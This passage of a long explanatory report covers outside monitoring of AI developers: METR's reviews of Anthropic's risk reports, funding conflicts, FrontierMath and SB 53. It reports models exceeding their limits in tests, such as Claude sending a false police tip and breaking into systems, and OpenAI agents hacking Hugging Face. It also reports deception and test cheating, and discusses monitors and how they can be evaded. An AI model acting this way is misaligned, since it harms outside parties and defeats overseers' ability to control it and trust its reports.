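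Other groups check whether companies keep their safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI was one of 16 companies that promised to publish rules for handling severe risks. It published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the document within three months. xAI missed its deadline of 10 May, and a campaign group called The Midas Project pointed this out three days later. xAI published a finished version in August. The criticism may have sped up publication, or xAI may simply have been running late. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has met a public deadline, but it is much harder for them to tell whether its staff follow the rules once they exist.

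Incident databases collect cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on published reports that readers submit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to write entries from news stories, and these entries can overstate a finding. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the whole model's development after assessments "revealed" that it might find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

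The entry is labeled as AI-written and has a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. A researcher who counted such entries without reading the original stories would still record a bigger event than the one that happened. Databases help researchers compare known incidents, but they depend on someone else finding the incidents first.

### Evaluators whom the developers let in

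METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, tests frontier models and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating on the tests. It also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR largely had to trust OpenAI's answers, but they made its staff more confident that their measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

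Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews these reports. For a pilot version in 2025, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for more evidence, and revised its review several times while Anthropic revised the report. This probably improved Anthropic's argument, but it also meant that METR helped shape the document it was judging and that readers never saw how strong the first draft was.

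METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, though METR did not claim that the risk was high. Anthropic prepared changes in response, and METR (2026) expected the public version to include them.

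Government testers also get inside access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so it is not an outside monitor in the usual sense, but in 2026 it made an alarming discovery. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, which was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 attempts, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

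The institute published its findings on 4 August. It documented 19 unsanctioned actions, including two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Among the 19 were attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in these tests.

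The misbehaviour appeared in nine of 43 attempts, or about 21 per cent. At that rate, a tester who made only ten attempts would have had roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rarer behaviour is much easier to miss. If a model misbehaved once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who made 43 attempts would miss it about 96 per cent of the time.

### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It reviews Anthropic's claim that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. Anthropic made the claim in its long *Risk Report* (2026), which includes Claude's review of the assessment of the risks Claude poses. The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of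 the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

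Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression. The review also came out 97 days after the date it assessed, which is a problem because reassurance based on models' limited capability lasts only until they improve. On the date assessed, Anthropic already had an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

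Anthropic volunteered some embarrassing facts in its risk report. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Like similar admissions in Anthropic's misuse report, these make the document more believable, but readers can't know whether Anthropic left out something worse.

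### Who decides what METR can publish?

The developer decides which outsiders to admit and what to show them, and usually has some control over what they publish. METR's terms have varied between projects.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February to March | Internal models and non-public evidence from four developers | Choose which of its non-public evidence METR could publish | METR noted in the text any redaction that was important to its conclusions |
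| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. According to posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one.

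Anthropic loosened its terms in the autumn. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture.

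The November assessment is an example of that trade. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a developer whose models help build their successors could pull ahead of rivals and regulators very quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set.

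Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence behind them. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what the evaluators could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

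Anthropic redacted nothing when METR had read only one document, but it redacted a great deal when METR had seen much more. Giving outside reviewers more access may therefore improve their judgment while making it harder for the public to check. Readers have to trust the people who saw the secret evidence, as they did when Washington warned that Russia would invade Ukraine.

METR at least shows readers where they have to take its word. Its review of a report on Opus 4.6 listed public and non-public evidence separately, and under later terms it could reveal whether a finding depended significantly on redacted material. The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks more of the evidence itself should be public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator cannot verify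 a company's claims the way an accountant checks its books. While experts are still working out what counts as good evidence, letting many people examine the data is better than relying on one small team's verdict.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding details of how it trains models, since they could help criminals or competitors. If METR published a method that sped up AI research, it could increase the danger it was trying to measure. These risks are a better reason to withhold technical methods than to withhold examples of weak monitoring, unless the examples would teach a model or a spy how to avoid being caught.

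Critics also doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing anything. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but an AI company could lawfully end its arrangement with METR whenever the evaluators became inconvenient. METR's power comes from publicity, so a company that did this would attract suspicion.

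METR also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### Leaks and resignations

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. These faults mattered more because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1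 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

OpenAI's staff knew first, and the public learned before the planned release date. The report probably did not change the decision to cancel, since OpenAI had already made it, but it put the reasons on record, so anyone assessing the next model knew what to ask about. However, nobody outside OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra to see how bad the deception was, and OpenAI might have announced the cancellation itself a few days later.

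Some exclusive stories come from the company itself rather than from a leak. OpenAI gave Axios the August story about Astra's hacking abilities, so it could choose the timing and wording. A leak is better evidence that a company wanted to keep something quiet, but the source may have a grievance or know only some of the facts.

Leaks are more convincing when they include documents. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not sign agreements never to criticise the company. Reporters could quote the agreements, and within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce those terms. Employees who had left earlier knew about the terms, but the terms discouraged them from saying so.

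Public resignations in 2026 conveyed alarm more than new facts. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson was unusually well placed to judge, but outsiders can't verify his claim about the culture as Vox's readers could verify the terms of a contract by reading it.

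### Incidents that nobody noticed at first

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The public learned of it ten to fourteen weeks after it was sent, depending on the day in July. Anthropic called the impact of the actions minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

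The police had the tip and Anthropic had the record of Claude sending it, but neither recognised what had happened. No benchmark tester or journalist had reported it either, and no incident database listed it. A false tip looks like any other junk from the internet, so to identify the incident, an outsider would have had to connect the tip with a particular model on a particular day.

Anthropic had also overlooked a more serious case, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done, from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three such incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but the testers had connected it to the real internet by mistake.

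The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened. METR's request for records led Anthropic to the break-in, a benefit of outside access that a list of an evaluator's own findings would leave out.

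Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others that were as bad or worse. The October cases, which Anthropic judged to have had minimal impact, do not necessarily contradict that result, but a reader of the September announcement would hardly have expected them.

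No outside team could repeat that search by hand. Six people working full time would need about 13 years to read 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each. A random sample would not help much either. If each of the four incidents occupied a single transcript, an evaluator who read 10,000 of the 481 million would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of seeing any of them. Evaluators therefore need AI to read the transcripts, preferably a model from another developer, because Claude might overlook the kind of misconduct it had committed in the test.

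OpenAI was also slow to notice when its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found out a week later, and that an unreleased model played a key part alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its test systems better and monitored its agents more closely. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

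METR investigated the agents' behaviour afterwards. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice because the data they had received was too limited. The extra visits improved the final report, but OpenAI could have chosen not to allow them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter the company built in response to its own incidents. The filter checks for attempts to escape a test or reach the internet, blocks them and alerts a person. It could cut the delay in detection from months to seconds for the behaviour it recognises. Nobody will hear promptly about the attempts it misses, and outsiders will probably hear about the ones it blocks only if Anthropic publishes them.

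### What a developer can still hide

Even with employee-like access, an evaluator sees only what an employee can see. Companies keep some projects from most of their staff, and OpenAI restricted internal access to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face hack. An evaluator may therefore not know which systems to ask about. Logs can also be incomplete, as Anthropic's missing transcripts showed, and a company that wanted to deceive its evaluators could avoid keeping logs.

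Suppose a developer trains a powerful model on chips it already owns, lets 30 researchers use it and tells nobody else. Benchmark testers have no model to test, and satellite images show the same data centre as before. Incident databases have no entry for the model because there is no news story about it. METR might find the model if the developer has given it access to the right systems, but the developer might have redacted that part of METR's report or never given it access at all. The public would then depend on one of the 30 researchers to disclose the model.

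## Who pays the monitors, and why should anyone believe them?

A researcher who wants to reveal a hidden AI model needs someone outside the company to check the story and publish it, and that person usually needs to be paid. Monitors get their money from foundations, governments, customers, individual donors and sometimes the companies they watch. Any of these funders could influence what monitors investigate or publish. But a motive to distort findings doesn't prove that anyone did so, and the evidence differs by funding source.

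### Foundations and volunteers

Eliot Higgins started Bellingcat in 2014 with just under £60,000 from an online appeal. Its income in 2024 was €10.7 million, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| Source of income, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and other non-profits | €8.30 million | 78% |
| Workshops, talks and media productions | €0.72 million | 7% |
| Lotteries | €0.71 million | 7% |
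| Individuals | €0.55 million | 5% |
| Companies | €0.31 million | 3% |
| Governments | €0.06 million | 0.6% |

Foundations and other non-profits gave more than three times what Bellingcat had budgeted. It spent €5 million that year and ended with a general reserve of €7.3 million, enough to keep going for about 17 months without income. A donor who disliked an investigation therefore could not quickly close Bellingcat by withdrawing a grant. But its report names eight funders without the amount each gave, so readers can't tell whether one donor supplied most of the money. In its *Fundraising and gift acceptance policy* (2025), Bellingcat promises to disclose all funding sources except most individual donors, whose names it withholds for privacy and security.

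Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Its *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, totalling about $50 million since June 2022. About 96 per cent of that, including $22.7 million in October 2026, came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

Grant-makers can shape research by choosing which projects to pay for. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $2.7 million for Epoch AI's data-centre tracker, which is one reason outsiders know more about data centres than about most other parts of the industry. Donors may also have money in the companies being monitored. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in 2025. Yet in October 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which Anthropic's model did much worse than OpenAI's, the opposite of what one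 would expect if these donors were influencing its results.

Nobody pays volunteers, but they tend to choose subjects they already care about. Bellingcat's organised volunteer group grew from 19 to 104 members in 2024 and contributed to 13 publications. Higgins writes that the community studying Ukraine took years to build, which makes the method harder to use in places without such a community. Curiosity can also lead volunteers to a neglected story. A conversation on Bellingcat's public chat server led to an investigation of a ship that had spilled 35,000 barrels of fuel oil off Tobago. Staff and volunteers identified the ship's owners and found the tug responsible in Angola, which led to the tug's arrest.

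### Governments and the cuts of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump froze American foreign aid, and his administration later cancelled many grants, including much of the support for independent media and democracy groups. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an international network of investigative journalists, laid off about a fifth of its staff. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab lost State Department money for tracing Ukrainian children taken to Russia, and turned to private donations to continue. Bellingcat had much less to lose, since its named funders in 2024 included no US government body. But groups that lost American grants probably applied to the same foundations that support Bellingcat.

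Governments can also restrict what their money pays for. In December 2024 a group of news outlets including France's Mediapart reported that the US government had provided about half of OCCRP's funding over the previous decade, and that OCCRP could not use that money to investigate American affairs. OCCRP denied that donors influenced its reporting and said it covered the United States with other money. The restriction is good evidence that the funder limited OCCRP's choice of subjects, but not that OCCRP changed any findings.

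### Customers

Companies that sell open-source intelligence benefit when governments buy more of it. Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* describes letters to Congress in 2025 in which vendors and former officials argued that recent AI allowed agencies to exploit large unclassified datasets for the first time. Kristin Wood, one of the signers, had proposed an open-source consortium of companies and government in 2024.

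The lobbying failed when Congress dropped the measures. The opponents had interests of their own. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wanted an exemption, and a Senate aide said the whole Defense Department opposed the measures. Defense One suggests that the agencies may have feared losing control over their work and budgets.

The best-documented distortion from commercial sales is in security firms' public reports, which rarely cover attacks on activists who can't afford protection. Satellite companies may face growing pressure from defence customers, which already provide a large share of some firms' revenue. In July 2025 Planet signed a €240 million agreement funded by the German government. Planet withheld images during the Iran war, as one would expect of a company that depends on such customers, though it may also have been trying to protect troops. Bellingcat lists Planet among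 partners whose support includes donated services, so the blackout could affect the images Bellingcat is given as well as those it buys.

Epoch AI has also worked for investment firms, including Bridgewater and Sequoia, and invests some of its own money in AI and chip shares. It reasons that the shares would bring in more money if AI became more important, which is when its research would matter most. The shares also give it a small stake in an industry whose growth it measures.

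Newspapers depend partly on subscribers, who may prefer stories about companies they know. This might be why Western newspapers publish more leaks from OpenAI and Anthropic than from Chinese developers. Another reason might be that employees of Chinese developers face greater danger if they talk.

### The FrontierMath dispute

When Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for it. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 per cent on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. That day Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

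In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post also said that most of them thought only Epoch AI would use their work. Meyer (2025) titled a Fortune newsletter *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* after the critics' reaction.

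Critics also worried about what OpenAI had received for its money. A model that has seen the answers during training can score well without being able to solve the problems. Epoch AI had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on them. It then published the main terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.
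- Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission before OpenAI announced o3's score.
- The agreement did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

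Epoch AI could therefore blame the contract for its public silence, but not for failing to tell the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization had made mistakes. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it tested the model on the separate set, The Decoder reported.

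A set of 50 problems can expose a large advantage from seeing the answers, but could easily miss a small one. A model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would get 12 or 13 right on average, but its score would fall anywhere from 7 to 18 about 95 per cent of the time. If it scored 25 per cent on the problems OpenAI had answers to, solving only three of the 50 would be suspicious, but nobody could tell from a score of nine whether seeing the answers had helped. OpenAI would also have the wording of the 50 problems, so in principle it could pay someone else to solve them.

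OpenAI had a say in when the public learned who had paid for the test, and the evidence of that distortion is firm. Nobody has shown that OpenAI also trained o3 on the answers. Epoch AI's own test in April gave o3 a much lower score than OpenAI's had, but the two tests were not directly comparable.

Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding to future contributors and the public from the start. It now lists its work for AI companies, but not the amounts, and may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. OpenAI was still a client in 2026, when its projects included an audit of FrontierMath's data. Other donors have also supported the benchmark, including Coefficient Giving, which gave $70,000 for improvements.

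### Refusing the companies' money

METR accepts no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* adds that it can't take donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. She also wrote that fundraising limited recruitment, especially given how much AI companies were paying.

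METR still gets a lot of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for engineering and general research as well as for testing them. This access is valuable, and a developer could withdraw it. That did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026, but it is harder to know whether METR avoids some subjects to keep its access. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office, but it doesn't list how much each supporter gives.

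OpenAI has also offered money to people who study AI's harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that critics called a $2 million research programme "grantwashing", arguing that small grants could create conflicts of interest while leaving the largest risks unstudied. PICO California, a community network, received $450,000 in a separate OpenAI Foundation grant and planned to stay in a coalition that campaigns for the foundation to be more accountable, which suggests that funding does not always silence critics.

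### What could stand in for a licence?

Even a monitor with no conflicts of interest can be incompetent. No authority licenses open-source analysts, voters don't elect them, and they have no common training. Korda writes that most nuclear analysts outside government, himself included, taught themselves. The Federation of American Scientists trained just over two dozen people at its first boot camp in 2025 and received more than 250 applications for the second. Practitioners have considered a central body to judge open-source work, but Ashdown points out that imposing standards on what private people publish would raise free-speech problems.

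Analysts can instead let readers check their work. Bellingcat promises to publish its methods with its findings and never to use anonymous sources. This works well when the evidence is a public photograph, but less well when it is a leaked phone record that readers can't get. Citizen Lab's Ronald Deibert and his colleague Masashi Crete-Nishihata describe using "research warrants", which explain in the published report why the researchers took on a case and what justified their methods. These warrants have no legal force, but critics can challenge the specific reasons they give.

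The Berkeley Protocol sets out a much fuller procedure. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office wrote it for people who use online evidence to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. The protocol tells investigators to plan their searches, record how they found each item, preserve it, verify it and avoid collecting personal information they don't need.

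An investigator who saves a video under the protocol records its web address and the time, then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Years later, a court can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The hash does not show that the video was genuine when the investigator found it, so the investigator also has to check where and when someone filmed it.

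Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network, a group of human rights lawyers, developed a procedure for producing evidence that courts could use. By the end of 2024 Bellingcat had logged more than 4,100 incidents of harm to civilians in Ukraine and located over 2,150 of them. It had also helped demonstrate the work to Ukrainian judges and lawyers in a mock trial involving an International Criminal Court judge. The unit responsible was due to close by mid-2025. Most open-source findings never reach a court, so no opposing lawyer looks for mistakes in them.

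Publishing corrections is an easier safeguard, as Epoch AI does in its public log of changes to its data-centre estimates. But Ashdown notes that corrections consistently get less attention than the original claim. Replication is better when a second team uses different evidence. Other groups can repeat a benchmark test on a public AI model, but they can't repeat the work METR did with material that Anthropic has redacted.

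### People in the evidence

Publishing a method in full can endanger people who never agreed to help. Suppose someone secretly films a military convoy from a window. To prove where the video was filmed, an analyst matches the rooftops to a satellite image and marks the camera's position. If the analyst publishes the marked image, the police can use it to find the flat. Ashdown observes that people who post such material publicly may not realise how useful it is.

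The analyst could publish the convoy's location but not the camera's, and let a second group check the rest in confidence. Readers would then have to trust both groups, but that is often reasonable when it protects the person who filmed. An anonymous hobbyist who posts findings within minutes will rarely arrange such a check, and a false accusation can do damage before anyone corrects it. The work can also harm analysts, some of whom spend long periods studying footage of killings.

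### Lawsuits, subpoenas and threats

Even an accurate finding can be expensive to defend. In 2021 Yevgeny Prigozhin sued Higgins in London for linking him to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. The case collapsed the following year, and Prigozhin later admitted that he had founded Wagner. Higgins said the case had left him with about £70,000 in costs, more than he had raised to start Bellingcat.

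Some monitors face physical danger. Bellingcat's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) explains that the group invested in its own security staff because it had a growing number of adversaries. In 2025 a London court jailed six Bulgarians for spying for Russia. Their targets included Christo Grozev, who had investigated Navalny's poisoning for Bellingcat. Forbidden Stories' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes attacks on journalists ranging from discrediting and prosecution to murder. Forbidden Stories continues the work of silenced reporters, which makes violence less effective at stopping a story.

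In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to an NBC News count cited by Futurism. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, who opposed its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. One recipient was Encode, a three-person group that had helped draft California's AI transparency law and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home. OpenAI sought information about any role Musk had in founding or funding Encode. Calvin said it also demanded his messages about the law with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

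The Midas Project, which had caught xAI missing a safety deadline, received a similar demand. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote on X that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Calvin and Johnston both said Musk did not fund them.

In a post quoted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk and incomplete disclosure of its funding raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit and said OpenAI had not opposed the California law. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

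Asking who funds a critic is reasonable, and monitors that publish their donors give companies less excuse to demand more. Suspicion about Musk's money is a much weaker reason to ask for a critic's conversations with former employees. Even if Encode and The Midas Project handed over nothing, an OpenAI employee thinking of talking to them would have learned that the company might try to find out. OpenAI may not have intended to discourage employees from talking, but monitors could still lose the only people who can tell them about unreleased models.

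### Are intelligence agencies more trustworthy?

Elected committees can question intelligence officials in secret and cut an agency's budget, while outside monitors face no such oversight. Ashdown acknowledges that this oversight has sometimes failed. Voters can't judge most of an agency's work because they never see it.

Agencies also have a paymaster. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. The council had contradicted the White House's claim that Venezuela's government directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard's office said she was removing people who had politicised intelligence. Whatever her reason, other analysts could see that they might lose their jobs over an unwelcome assessment.

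Outsiders were able to discredit Iranian exiles' story of a secret enrichment plant at Lavizan-3 within a week because the exiles had published a photograph they said showed its door. The American public had no comparable chance to examine the secret evidence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

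## What must governments supply for outside monitoring of AI to work?

A researcher who discovers that a company is hiding a powerful AI model can publish the fact, but can't make the company hand over its records or switch the model off. Governments can do both, and they can also send inspectors into a data centre and use spies or intercepts to learn about foreign developers. Outsiders, however, can publish without waiting for clearance and say openly that officials are wrong.

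Outside monitors can also watch the government. The main AI safety bill in Congress excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so its safeguards would not cover an agency's dangerous but lawful use of a model. Official testers need monitoring too, since the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests affected real organisations in 2026. The institute reported this itself, but a less candid body might not have.

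By December 2026, several governments had passed laws that give outsiders something to check, but much of what companies must disclose under them goes only to officials.

| Source of information | What reaches the public | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model, with redactions; a yearly summary of incidents | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and employees' reports |
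| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and a yearly report from a new state office | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of each model's training data, and sometimes summaries of safety documents | Full safety frameworks, reports on each model, and incident reports |
| Government AI institutes | The results they choose to publish | Full results, and unreleased models |

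### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under which companies would disclose how they manage risks and officials would check those disclosures. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes sense to start with such laws, which help governments collect evidence, because regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed.

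The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold, so the law would not cover a similar model.

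Published frameworks give outsiders a standard to hold companies to. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The dispute was partly about ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework, and any law that lets companies draft their own rules has this weakness.

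Officials have no routine way to catch violations of SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outside monitors therefore do part of the state's job without its power to demand documents.

### Incidents that the law missed

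SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law's first big test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during testing. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes serious harm, and the hack apparently injured nobody.

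In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as a law OpenAI once fought, although OpenAI's Jason Kwon had denied opposing it.

A wider definition would help, but a shorter deadline might not. One of Claude's break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not notice it until August, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have started only then. To shorten such delays, a law would have to require developers to keep complete logs and search them regularly.

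The public may learn little even about the incidents that companies do report. The law, as published on CounselStack, exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from California's public records act. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will combine incidents and leave out companies' names. If it shows three incidents among half a dozen developers, readers won't know whether one company had all three.

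The secrecy matters most for unreleased models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risk from internal use. State officials might therefore know about a danger unknown to benchmark testers and journalists. But they would be relying on the developer's own assessment, and no outsider could tell them what it had left out.

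### New York and the European Union

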